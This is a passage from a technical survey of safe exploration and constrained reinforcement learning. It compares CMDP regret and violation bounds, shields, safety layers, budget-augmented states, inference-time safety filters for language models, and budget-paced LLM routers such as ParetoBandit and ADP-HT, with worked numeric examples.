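CV-OPS, from the same paper as S-OPS, shows that a learner without a known baseline doesn't have to lose this much. It searches for a safe policy for a limited number of episodes, then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline. The search uses two opposing learning algorithms. One looks for the policy with the smallest violation, and the other picks the limit that this policy breaks most. Breaches occur mainly during the search, so positive violation stays constant while regret grows like √T.

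The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with T, and assumes a slack below 1.

| Method | What the learner has to know | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Some policy meets the limit | √T | Positive, √T |
| OptPess-LP | A baseline policy and its cost | √T / slack | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The amount of slack | √T / slack | Signed, constant |
| CV-OPS | Some policy has slack | √T / slack² | Positive, 1 / slack⁴ |
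| FlexDOME | The amount of slack | T^(5/6) | Positive, nearly constant |

FlexDOME's regret bound doesn't let good episodes offset bad ones, while CV-OPS's does. This difference hardly matters if rewards stay the same over time, because breaking the limit can raise expected reward above that of the best permitted policy by at most the optimal Lagrange multiplier times the excess, and CV-OPS's total excess is bounded by a constant. Unlike CV-OPS, FlexDOME guarantees that its last policy converges, so the operator can stop learning and keep that policy. CV-OPS's constant bound on violation can still be large when there is little slack. At a slack of 0.1, it is 10,000 before constant factors.

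Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, with five runs per method. FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero, while two penalty-based methods without a margin oscillated and kept accumulating breaches. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than one of those methods. But they multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative, so the experiment supports the design but doesn't test the guarantee.

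Learners can also explore under limits on individual steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows breaches during exploration but aims to keep their total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. It assumes that a safe policy exists from the first state, but the learner doesn't have to know that policy.

### How many episodes a good final policy takes

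An operator who plans to stop learning at some point may care more about how long it takes to get a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two requirements. Under the relaxed one, the final policy may be up to ε worse than the best permitted policy and up to ε over the limit. Under the strict one, it may be up to ε worse but must not exceed the limit at all. Their method needs about this many episodes:

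relaxed: S × A × H³ / ε²

strict: S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × slack²)

For 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, ε = 0.1 and a slack of 0.5, this gives 1.25 million episodes under the relaxed requirement and 125 million under the strict one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The strict requirement takes more episodes because the learner has to aim below the limit by a margin. When there is little slack, even a small margin can greatly reduce the reward, so the learner has to estimate costs more accurately to keep the margin small.

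The relaxed figure matches the lower bound for learning with no limit. An operator who can tolerate a tiny excess therefore needs almost no extra episodes to learn under the limit. The strict figure matches a lower bound from a related setting, in which costs are discounted and the learner can query a simulator at any state.

Both figures are only about the policy at the end.

### No slack, or costs that change

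If the limit in the running example were exactly 1 cent, "always short" would meet it with no slack. The mixing rule would then give a share of zero, which rules out cautious exploration, and bounds that divide by the slack would become infinite. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, show that a learner can still learn while keeping the growth of both regret and positive violation to around √T, even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. This requires costs to vary around fixed averages and the learner to be optimistic about them.

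Costs that change arbitrarily are a bigger problem. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues proved that no learner can then guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, even with a single state. This is because the best fixed policy in hindsight may exceed the limit in some episodes and make up for it in others, and the learner can't know in advance which those will be.

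For this case, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues guarantee only a fraction, ρ/(1 + ρ), of the reward that the best policy without any limit would earn. Here ρ now measures how far the safest policy stays below the limit at its worst action in its worst episode. With ρ = 0.25, the guarantee is a fifth of that reward, and since ρ can't exceed 1, it is never more than half. Violation still grows only like √T, but it is signed, so episodes below the limit can offset those above it.

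Most services fall in between, with costs that are usually stable but change now and then. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues study bandit problems of this kind in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026). They measure the total change, C, by adding up, over all rounds, how far the average costs are from one fixed set of values. If the cost of one form of reply shifts by 0.1 for 1,000 rounds out of a million and then returns to normal, C is 100.

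Positive violation then grows like √T + C, which is 1,100 in this example. Regret has the same bound if the learner sees what every action would have cost in each round. If it sees only the cost of the action it took, as is usual for a service, the regret bound becomes √T + C√T, or 101,000.

The method for the second case starts with about √T rounds of choosing actions uniformly at random to collect data on all of them. It does not enforce the limit during these rounds, so as it stands it is unsuitable for anyone who has a known baseline and needs to stay within the limit from the start.

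### Problems too large to list every state

Visit counts are useless if the system almost never returns to the same state. It then has to assume that similar states have similar costs, so that it can use a cost measured in one state to estimate the costs in others.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, explores values of a setting, such as a controller's gain or the length of a reply, while keeping within the limit. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near measured points and grows with distance from them. The method starts from at least one value that the operator knows to be safe. It then tries only values in its safe set, which are those whose cost is within the limit even in the worst case.

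Suppose the operator knows that 100 more tokens add at most 1 cent to the cost of a reply. A 100-token reply costs 1 cent, so under a limit of 2 cents per reply, anything up to 200 tokens is safe. The assistant tries 200 tokens and measures a cost of 1.4 cents, which extends the safe set to 260 tokens. Real measurements are noisy, so the method would use the upper end of the interval instead of 1.4. The assistant might then try a setting because it might be the best one or because measuring it might enlarge the safe set.

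The method can't reach safe options that are separated from its starting point by unsafe ones. If replies of 300 to 400 tokens are too expensive but 500-token replies are cheap because a different model writes them, the safe set never reaches 500. The method also relies entirely on the assumed rate of 1 cent per 100 tokens. If costs can rise faster than that, the learner can break the limit even when it has calculated that it is safe.

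*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods of this type have worked on real systems, but usually handle only a few settings and ignore how one decision affects the next. Its method, SOOPER, is for problems with continuous states and actions, such as robot control. SOOPER starts from a cautious prior policy, which can come from recorded data or a simulator, and learns a model of the environment along with an estimate of how uncertain that model is.

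At each step *t*, the exploring policy proposes an action *a*. SOOPER carries it out only if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

where γ is the discount factor. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking *a* in state *s* and following the prior policy from then on. It includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

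Suppose a conversation has a limit of 7 cents and no discounting. The assistant has spent 1 cent and is considering a long reply that costs 4 cents, after which the prior policy would need 1 more cent to finish. The model has little data on this kind of question, so it adds a penalty of 2 cents. The total is 8 cents, which is over the limit, so the prior policy takes over. When more data have reduced the penalty to half a cent, the total is 6.5 cents and the assistant gives the long reply.

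SOOPER does its riskier exploration inside the learned model, where exceeding the limit harms nobody. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over in reality, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. Training therefore favours policies that avoid handing over to the prior policy, but only if they earn more reward.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode keeps its expected discounted cost within the limit, and they also bound the total regret during learning. The proof needs several strong assumptions:

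- the prior policy is safe under every model that fits the initial data, and from every state it costs no more than the best permitted policy;
- the operator knows how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change between neighbouring states and actions;
- the model's uncertainty really does cover the truth.

The last assumption is the most worrying in practice. A model that is overconfident in unfamiliar states adds too small a penalty, so the fallback comes too late. The experiments use neural networks instead of the mathematical model in the proof, so the guarantee depends on how well those networks estimate their own uncertainty.

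According to Wendl and colleagues, earlier methods with a similar aim have other weaknesses. ActSafe ignores reward when it explores, so it may perform poorly while it learns. MASE needs an emergency stop that works in any state. SAILR, like SOOPER, ends an episode when its backup policy steps in, but SAILR's guarantee holds only if such interventions become rare, and nobody has shown when they do.

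Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on Safety Gym, on a second set of simulated control tasks and on real hardware. They report that it did substantially better than competing methods on both safety and reward, whether the prior policy came from recorded data or a simulator. The results are encouraging for robots, which often already have a cautious controller and operate where physics limits how abruptly things can change. Text generators have no comparable limit, since changing one word in a question can turn a harmless reply into a dangerous one.

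## Blocking actions before they take effect

In SOOPER and many other methods, the learner can propose any action, but a separate check determines which action the system takes. SOOPER's check relies on a model that SOOPER learns along the way. If designers know enough about what the environment can do, they can compute a check before learning begins.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a precomputed check a shield. The designer supplies a safety specification, an exact rule the system may never break. The rule can be as simple as keeping a water tank above 1 litre, or it can involve time, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds after opening it. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. This model must include every event that happens in reality, but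 it can also include events that never do.

Software then treats the problem as a game. In each round the environment makes a move, such as a customer's question, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. Under the definition in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a state is safe if some strategy keeps the system out of trouble whatever the environment does. The set of these states is called the winning region, and a standard procedure finds it:

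1. Start with all states that don't break the rule.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

In each state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines two ways of connecting a shield to a learner. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe, so the shield also needs a rule for picking the replacement.

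If the model covers everything the environment can do and the system starts in the winning region, the system never breaks the rule, even at the start of learning and however bad the learner's proposals are. The computation can also be manageable in a complicated environment, because the model only has to include what matters for the rule. For example, a model for keeping a conversation within a budget might track only the money and the number of replies left, and leave out what the customer is asking about.

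### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose an assistant has 3 units of budget left and can choose between actions that cost at most 1, 2 or 5 units. A check that covers only the next step allows the 1-unit and 2-unit actions and blocks the 5-unit one. If the assistant takes the 2-unit action and it costs the full amount, 1 unit remains, which allows one more 1-unit action. If that also costs the full amount, the check blocks any third action, even if the conversation needs one.

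A shield prevents this by keeping enough in reserve for the cheapest way to finish. If *k* actions are still to come, including the current one, an action with maximum cost *m* is safe only if

m + (k − 1) × 1 ≤ remaining budget

With 3 units left, this gives:

| Actions still to come | Costs at most 1 | Costs at most 2 | Costs at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
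| 3 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In the last row, no action guarantees that the assistant will finish within the budget. A shield in place from the start would have kept it out of this state. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

Looking one step ahead is enough if the assistant can always stop at no cost. Otherwise, even the lowest-cost action can be unsafe. Suppose a short reply costs at most 1 unit but occasionally brings the customer back with a complaint that only a 5-unit handover to a human can settle. With 3 units left, the shield has to block the short reply even if such a complaint follows only one conversation in a thousand, because the game includes every possible outcome, however rare. An operator who only needs to keep the average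 within the limit would lose many useful replies this way.

### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

A list of permitted actions is impractical when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces in a robot's joints. For these, Kushwaha and colleagues point to the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018), which moves each proposed action to the nearest one that meets the limit. The calculation is simplest if the cost of the next step is linear in the action. Write the cost as c₀ + g · a, where *a* is the list of numbers that make up the action and *g* says how much each of them adds to the cost. The corrected action is then

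a′ = a − max(0, (c₀ + g · a − d) / ‖g‖²) × g

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *g*. If the proposal is within the limit *d*, it stays as it is. Otherwise the formula moves it just far enough to meet the limit.

Suppose the assistant chooses how long a reply to write and how much background text to read first. Writing costs 2 cents per 1,000 tokens and reading costs 1 cent. The policy proposes reading 3,000 tokens and writing 2,000, which would cost 7 cents when the limit is 2 cents. The formula subtracts 2,000 tokens from the writing and 1,000 from the reading. The corrected action meets the limit, but the assistant now reads 2,000 tokens and writes nothing. The nearest permitted action can be useless because two actions can be close together and still earn very different rewards.

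The designer must know or estimate how the cost depends on the action in each state. If the cost formula is correct and some action meets the limit, no step exceeds the limit. But the correction accounts for only one step at a time, so it can lead to a dead end like the one above. One remedy is a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the system can approach the edge of its safe region. Kushwaha and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2019) that uses these functions to keep motors within their limits during learning.

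### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Instead of correcting the policy from outside, a designer can let it see the remaining budget, as *Saute RL* does. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, describe the construction and adapt it to text. The remaining budget *z* starts at the limit *d*, and after a step that costs *c* it becomes

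new z = (z − c) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, this is ordinary subtraction. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 3 units becomes 2.22 after a 1-unit step, because later costs count for less. The reward also changes:

new reward = r if z > 0, and −n if z ≤ 0

where *n* is a very large penalty. Any standard algorithm can now learn the task without a separate limit. A policy that takes *z* into account can save money early in a conversation if it expects an expensive question later.

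Ji and colleagues prove that if the penalty *n* for a breach is infinite and the best policy still has a finite expected score, this policy keeps within the budget with probability one. Any chance of a breach would make its expected score minus infinity. In practice *n* is finite, so a small chance of a breach can be worth taking. With *n* = 10, an action that gains 0.20 in quality improves the expected score as long as it raises the chance of a breach on the last step by less than 2 percentage points.

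The method needs no model of the environment, only a nonnegative cost that the system can measure at every step. Its guarantee applies to the best policy, not to the policies used during learning. The learner has to exceed its budget to experience the penalty, so an operator who can't accept this has to add a shield. The policy then uses the budget in the state to plan, while the shield blocks actions that would exceed it.

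### How blocking affects learning

The learner gets no data on the effects of a blocked action. If a check blocks all long replies because they may cost 20 cents, the learner never learns that they cost 4 cents. The mixing rule in the previous section avoids this by letting a few long replies through, but a shield can't do that if the rule it enforces allows no exceptions.

Replacing actions can also distort the data on the actions that the shield allows. Suppose a post-shield in the running example replaces half of all proposed long replies with short ones, and the learner records each result under the action it proposed. It then estimates the quality of a long reply at 0.70 and its cost at 2.5 cents, when the true figures are 0.80 and 4 cents. The learner should record the action that the system took. Methods such as PPO and CPO assume that the data come from the policy they are updating,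 so they also need the action probabilities of the policy and shield combined. A pre-shield makes this easier because the learner chooses only from permitted actions.

The policy may also come to depend on the check. If a long reply that the check replaces earns the same reward as a short reply the policy chose itself, training gives the policy no signal to stop proposing long ones. An adjustable penalty on cost doesn't help, because the check keeps the measured cost within the limit and the penalty never rises. An assistant trained this way may propose a long reply every time, spending 2 cents on average while the check is in place and 4 cents if somebody removes it.

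Alshiekh and colleagues intend their shield to stay in place after training, which is the safest option. The designer can also subtract a small penalty from the reward each time the shield replaces an action. This teaches the policy to avoid blocked actions without the system having to carry them out, but it also teaches the policy to avoid harmless actions that the shield blocks by mistake.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

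A more restrictive approach is to let a policy that is already safe collect all the data, which the learner uses to work out a better policy. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) calls the safe policy the behaviour policy. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to compare them. It can come from a hand-written controller or from recordings of safe behaviour.

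In ordinary Q-learning, the learner estimates Q(s, a), which here is the expected future reward after action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves its estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q value in the next state. That highest value may belong to an action that nobody has tried. Lim and colleagues point out that a learner that never sees anything unsafe can mistake such an action for a safe one and overrate it. They therefore replace the highest value with

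κ × ln( sum over actions *a* of b(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) / κ) )

where b(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action *a*, mixed with a small uniform probability so that it is never zero. The setting κ controls how closely the result follows the behaviour policy. The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to b(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) / κ).

Suppose the behaviour policy always takes an action with a value of 0.6, and the learner wrongly estimates the value of the only other action as 2. Ordinary Q-learning would use 2. If the uniform mixing gives the untried action a probability of 0.5% and κ is 1, the formula gives 0.615, and the final policy takes the untried action 2% of the time. With κ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.47, and the final policy takes the untried action almost every time. So the method can keep data collection safe, but the safety of the final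 policy depends on κ and on how wrong the value estimates are.

Lim and colleagues tested their method on two small standard tasks. On a grid of 16 tiles with holes to avoid, their method and ordinary Q-learning both learned better policies than the behaviour policy that collected the data, but their method learned faster and more steadily. The other task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, where a tilt of more than 9 degrees counted as unsafe. With two possible actions, their method reached the best possible score from imperfect behaviour policies, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. It also generally tilted the pole less than methods with similar scores.

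The method did much worse when the actions were continuous and the behaviour policy imperfectly imitated recorded behaviour. It became too cautious and scored poorly, while some competitors did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and performance. They also acknowledge that a policy trained on safe recordings can still act unsafely when it runs, so in that setting they learn from the recordings alone.

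### Checking text before the user sees it

For a text generator, the simplest check scores each finished reply with a cost model, which is trained to rate how harmful a reply is. If the score is too high, the system discards the reply and tries again. The system has to hold back the text until the check is done. The check can protect users from harm, but it increases spending because discarded replies still cost money to generate. If an assistant generates 20 short replies at 1 cent each and sends the best one, it spends 20 cents, which exceeds a limit of 2 cents.

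*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that chooses among finished replies and doesn't track cost while a reply is being written. For each new prompt, it generates 20 replies and picks the one with the highest reward minus a penalty weight times cost. LARA calculates this weight in advance from 2,000 sample prompts with 20 replies each, by searching for the value at which the average cost meets the limit. The language model stays unchanged.

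On a small language model with 3 billion parameters, LARA kept the average cost within every achievable limit. The cost scores have no natural unit, and lower scores mean less harm. At a limit of −3, the penalty weight was zero because the average cost was already −3.5. The weight rose to 0.6 at a limit of −4 and 17.4 at −4.5, and a limit of −5 could not be met. Chittepu and colleagues found that LARA came close to methods that retrain the model, though one of those had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

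LARA limits only the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues also tried the cost penalty in methods that choose one token at a time, but in those methods the penalty is a rule of thumb with no exact guarantee.

InferenceGuard, the method of Ji and colleagues, sets a budget for each reply and tracks it during writing. The state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. The method works as follows:

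1. Generate 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Give a large penalty to every candidate that has used up the budget, and score the others by expected quality.
3. If no candidate is acceptable, try again, and avoid the tokens that the failed candidates used at the same positions.
4. Keep the best quarter of the candidates and continue from them until the reply is complete.

An optional critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished reply will stay within the budget. A one-step check can't look ahead in this way. Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to methods that write one token at a time was ineffective. The budget doesn't affect which tokens these methods choose until it runs out, and by then they can't change the earlier ones.

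InferenceGuard was tested on Alpaca, a model without safety training, and Beaver, a model with it. In the table, "kept" is the share of replies within the budget, and the times are averages per reply.

| Method | Alpaca: kept | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: kept | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200 finished replies, with budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
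| Block-by-block search, with budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard with the critic took about 65 times as long as Alpaca alone and 33 times as long as Beaver alone. On Alpaca, it also earned somewhat less reward than the plain block-by-block search.

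Choosing among 500 finished Alpaca replies with a fixed penalty on cost gave an average cost of −1.27, lower than the −1.01 of InferenceGuard with the critic. But only 52% of the chosen replies were within the budget, compared with 91% for InferenceGuard.

Under the theorem, the best policy never exceeds the budget, but nine percent of Alpaca's replies still did. The search tries only a limited number of candidates, so it may not find that policy. After the last retry, it continues with the candidates it has, even if none is acceptable. An operator who needs a firmer limit could send a fixed refusal at that point. The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, but the average costs in the experiments were below zero. Unless the system counts negative scores as zero, a harmless passage can offset a harmful one.

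### Why a learned filter guarantees less than a shield

A shield's guarantee is proved from its model, so it covers every sequence of events the model allows. A cost model learns from examples, and its accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar replies. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to judge the results, so "100%" means that this model scored every reply as within the budget, and the figure leaves out any harm it failed to detect.

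Searching through more candidates makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 2% of harmful replies and its errors are independent. One harmful reply has a 2% chance of getting through. If the generator produces 128 candidates and all are harmful, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%, and the system then sends it. Repeated attempts don't create this risk with a shield, because it blocks a forbidden action every time. A policy that trains against the filter can find the same gaps as a search, because harmful replies that pass still earn reward.

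A shield is no better than its model, though, and nobody has a finite model of everything users might ask or a precise rule for what counts as harmful text. Some limits on a text generator are exact enough for a shield to enforce, such as the number of tokens in a reply, the money left in an account or the tools the system may use. An operator can use a learned filter for harmful text, where nothing stronger is available.

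## Keeping a stream of language-model requests within a spending limit

Money is easier to limit than harm, because the supplier's bill gives the exact cost of every reply. An operator can also save a lot of it by choosing a different language model for different requests. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, compared three models on 1,824 test prompts:

| Model | Average cost per request | Average quality |
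|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

Gemini costs about 28 times as much as Mistral and is hardly better on average. But different models do best on different prompts, and picking the best one for each prompt would give an average quality of 0.963. A component that picks the model for each request is called a router.

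Researchers usually treat routing as a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the learner sees some information, the context, before each choice. Here the context is a list of numbers computed from the text of the request. The router sends the request to one model and observes the quality and cost of that model's reply, but not what the other models would have done. Each request affects later ones only by reducing the money left to spend.

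*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) added a hard budget of money or some other resource to the bandit problem. The run ends when the budget or the time runs out, so the best policy depends on how many requests are coming. Suppose the assistant in the running example has 200 cents. If it expects 50 questions, it can make every reply long and earn 40 points of quality. If it expects 100, the one-third mixture earns about 67, while long replies alone would still earn 40 because the money would run out halfway. If it expects 200, it should send only short replies, which earn 120.

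Because most services don't know how many requests they will get, Taberner-Miller replaces the hard budget with a limit on the average cost per request. Budget pacing means adjusting choices to keep spending within such a limit.

### How ParetoBandit works

ParetoBandit gives each model a score for the current request:

score = predicted quality + uncertainty bonus − (0.3 + λ) × scaled price

The predicted quality comes from a linear formula that the router fits to each model's past replies. The bonus is larger for models with little recent data on similar requests. The scaled price is 0 for a model that costs $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens and 1 for one that costs $0.10, and each tenfold increase in cost adds one third. The 0.3 is a fixed default weight, and λ is the adjustable penalty on cost.

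The scaled prices of Mistral and Gemini are 0.333 and 0.583. Even when λ is zero, Gemini is chosen over Mistral only if its predicted quality (including the bonus) is at least 0.075 higher.

After each reply, the router updates its record of spending and then λ:

smoothed spending = 0.95 × previous smoothed spending + 0.05 × latest cost

new λ = λ + 0.05 × (smoothed spending / limit − 1), kept between 0 and 5

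This is the price loop from the earlier section with two changes. Smoothing keeps a single expensive reply from moving λ too far, and dividing by the limit lets the same step size work for any budget.

There is also a rule that excludes expensive models outright. Whenever λ is above zero, the router considers only models with a price per token of at most

highest price in the portfolio / (1 + λ)

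Suppose the limit is $0.005 per request, smoothed spending starts at the limit, and λ starts at zero. One request costs $0.015 and the next five cost $0.0005 each.

| Request | Cost | Smoothed spending | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0150 | $0.00550 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | $0.0005 | $0.00525 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | $0.0005 | $0.00501 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | $0.0005 | $0.00479 | 0.0055 |
| 5 | $0.0005 | $0.00457 | 0.0012 |
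| 6 | $0.0005 | $0.00437 | 0 |

λ goes on rising during the first two cheap requests, because smoothed spending is still above the limit. At its peak of 0.0076, it takes less than 0.005 off Gemini's score, which would rarely change the choice. But under the published pseudocode, any λ above zero puts the ceiling below the highest price, so Gemini is unavailable for requests 2 to 6. Taberner-Miller describes the exclusion rule as a safety net against catastrophic overspending. In this example it does nearly all the work. It also acts almost entirely on the most expensive model, since λ would have to reach about 4.6 before the rule excluded Mistral.

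The six requests cost 1.75 cents in total, under a limit of 3 cents. The router makes little use of such savings later. For example, 100 requests at $0.0005 each save enough to cover the excess cost of 45 requests at $0.015 each. But λ rises above zero at the eighth $0.015 request in a row, and the router again stops choosing Gemini.

Suppliers change their prices and models, so the router also has to give old data less weight. ParetoBandit multiplies the weight of old data by 0.997 with each new request. A result from 333 requests ago therefore counts 37% as much as a new one, and a result from 1,000 requests ago counts 5% as much. If a model hasn't had a request for some time, its bonus grows, up to about 14 times its normal size, so that the router eventually tries the model again. When Taberner-Miller tuned the system for stable conditions alone, the best setting gave old and new data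 equal weight. The chosen setting reduced performance in stable conditions by only about 0.08%.

### What the tests found

An AI judge scored all three models' replies to every prompt in advance, so Taberner-Miller could replay the stream 20 times and show the router only the results of the models it chose. When prices and quality were stable, spending was 98% to 100% of every limit low enough to constrain it. At a limit of $0.00023 per request, the router sent 56% of requests to Llama and 44% to Mistral, and reached 92% of Gemini's quality at 2% of its cost.

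In the next test, Gemini was almost free for the middle third of the stream, and then its price went back up. The table shows spending as a multiple of the limit, for a tight limit of $0.0003 per request.

| Router | Normal price | Gemini almost free | Normal price again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Forgetting, fixed weight on cost | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| No forgetting, fixed weight on cost | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

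The acceptable result in the bottom row seems to be luck, because a fixed weight does not adjust to the limit. With a looser limit of $0.0019, the same router spent about three times the limit at normal prices, and with a limit between the two, it spent little more than half the limit. The middle row shows that forgetting makes overspending worse if nothing controls spending, because the growing bonuses send requests to expensive models whose estimates are uncertain.

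ParetoBandit also used the price cut to raise its average quality by 0.071 under the tight limit. According to the paper's abstract, the router keeps to its budget within 0.4%, but the 4% excess after the price went back up is a better guide to how well it keeps to its budget when conditions change.

In a third test, Mistral's quality fell to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. Under the middle limit, ParetoBandit cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%, and spending exceeded the limit by no more than about 1%. When Mistral recovered, its share rose more slowly than it had fallen, reaching only 54% by the end of the run. According to Taberner-Miller, a bandit without feedback on spending also detected the drop in quality, but overshot its cost target by up to 6.9 times.

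All of these results come from replays with fixed scores. Real users give noisy ratings, often late or not at all. The router also started with estimates from 8,374 earlier prompts. In a separate test without a spending limit, Taberner-Miller gave it estimates that ranked the cheapest model best and the most expensive worst. When the router gave these estimates heavy weight, its median quality loss was 37% higher than when it started with no earlier data.

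Taberner-Miller states that the usual √T bounds for bandits with knapsacks don't apply to ParetoBandit, because it limits the rate of spending rather than the total, smooths spending, excludes models and puts prices on a logarithmic scale. The price loop's usual bound on signed violation still holds for smoothed spending. As long as λ stays below its cap of 5, the total excess can't be more than 5 / 0.05 = 100 times the limit, which is 50 cents for a limit of $0.005 per request. No comparable bound is known for the quality of the replies.

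### When the money can run out

A limit on the average cost per request doesn't cap the total bill. With a limit of half a cent, 10,000 requests can cost $50 and 100,000 can cost $500. Many developers instead have a fixed monthly budget. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, aiming to solve as many tasks as possible before the money runs out.

Keeping within the limit is difficult because nobody knows what a reply will cost until the model has written it. The price per token and the length of the prompt are known beforehand, but the length of the reply isn't. In one version of the problem, the router may start a reply as long as any money is left. If the reply costs more than what is left, the customer still gets it, and then service ends. The operator can therefore overspend by part of the cost of one reply.

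This rule can change which model is best, even when the router knows all the averages. In an example by Qin and colleagues, the budget is 7.5 units and each task gets one attempt. A predictable model always costs 4 units and solves 75% of tasks. A risky model solves every task and usually costs 1 unit, but one time in five it costs 9 and ends the service. The risky model has the lower average cost, 2.6 units, and the higher success rate, so a router that goes by averages will always choose it. Working backwards from the last task gives the expected number of tasks solved for each first choice:

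| Tasks left | Risky model first | Predictable model first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.70 |

With two tasks left, overspending would affect little future service. With three to six left, it is worth avoiding the risk of a 9-unit reply. With seven or more, the 4 units for a predictable reply would be better spent on several cheap risky ones.

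Their method, ADP-HT, scores each model by

optimistic chance of solving the task − λ × cautious cost / allowance for the task

To find the cautious cost, the router divides possible reply lengths into a few intervals and estimates, for each boundary, an upper bound on the chance that the reply will be longer. Suppose these bounds are 25% for 1,000 tokens, 8% for 2,000 and 3% for 4,000. If the operator tolerates a 10% chance of a longer reply, the router budgets for 2,000 tokens. After each reply, λ rises if the cost was above its share of the remaining money and falls if it was below. When an attempt fails, the router tries again only if the best score exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of attempts and with overspending on the task.

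The guarantee covers only the cautious cost. Under several assumptions about the data, its excess over the true high-end cost is of order

2^(−K) + √(K/n)

for 2^K intervals and *n* past replies from the model. Finer intervals reduce the rounding but leave more boundaries to estimate. In the tests, four intervals were enough. With 16 or more, replies to one set of questions exceeded the cautious cost more often than the tolerance allowed. Qin and colleagues prove no bound on the number of tasks solved.

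The experiments gave the router up to four attempts per task. With $0.025 to spend, it solved an average of 216 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500, compared with 101 for the best competing method. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it solved 85, compared with 30. With the largest budgets, its lead over the budget-aware methods shrank to between two and five tasks. Given $0.30 for GPQA, a competing version of ParetoBandit adapted to a fixed number of tasks solved 235 questions for about $0.26, while ADP-HT solved 242 for about $0.30. ParetoBandit is not designed to use up its budget, so part of this gap reflects the methods' different aims.

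Removing the retry threshold, which sets when to give up on a task, cut the average on GPQA from 130 to 63 with a budget of $0.05. None of these budgets includes the cost of the earlier calls that the router learned from.

Qin and colleagues also compared ADP-HT with a commercial router, OpenRouter's AutoRouter, on 844 programming problems with one attempt each. With about $0.81 to spend, ADP-HT solved 682 problems and AutoRouter's cost-saving mode solved 372. With $1.62, however, the cost-saving mode solved 732, more than ADP-HT solved at any of its four larger budgets. Failed calls to the model suppliers lowered ADP-HT's results at those larger budgets, and each budget had only one run. ADP-HT's advantage at low budgets looks solid, but we can't tell from this comparison which router is better at larger ones.

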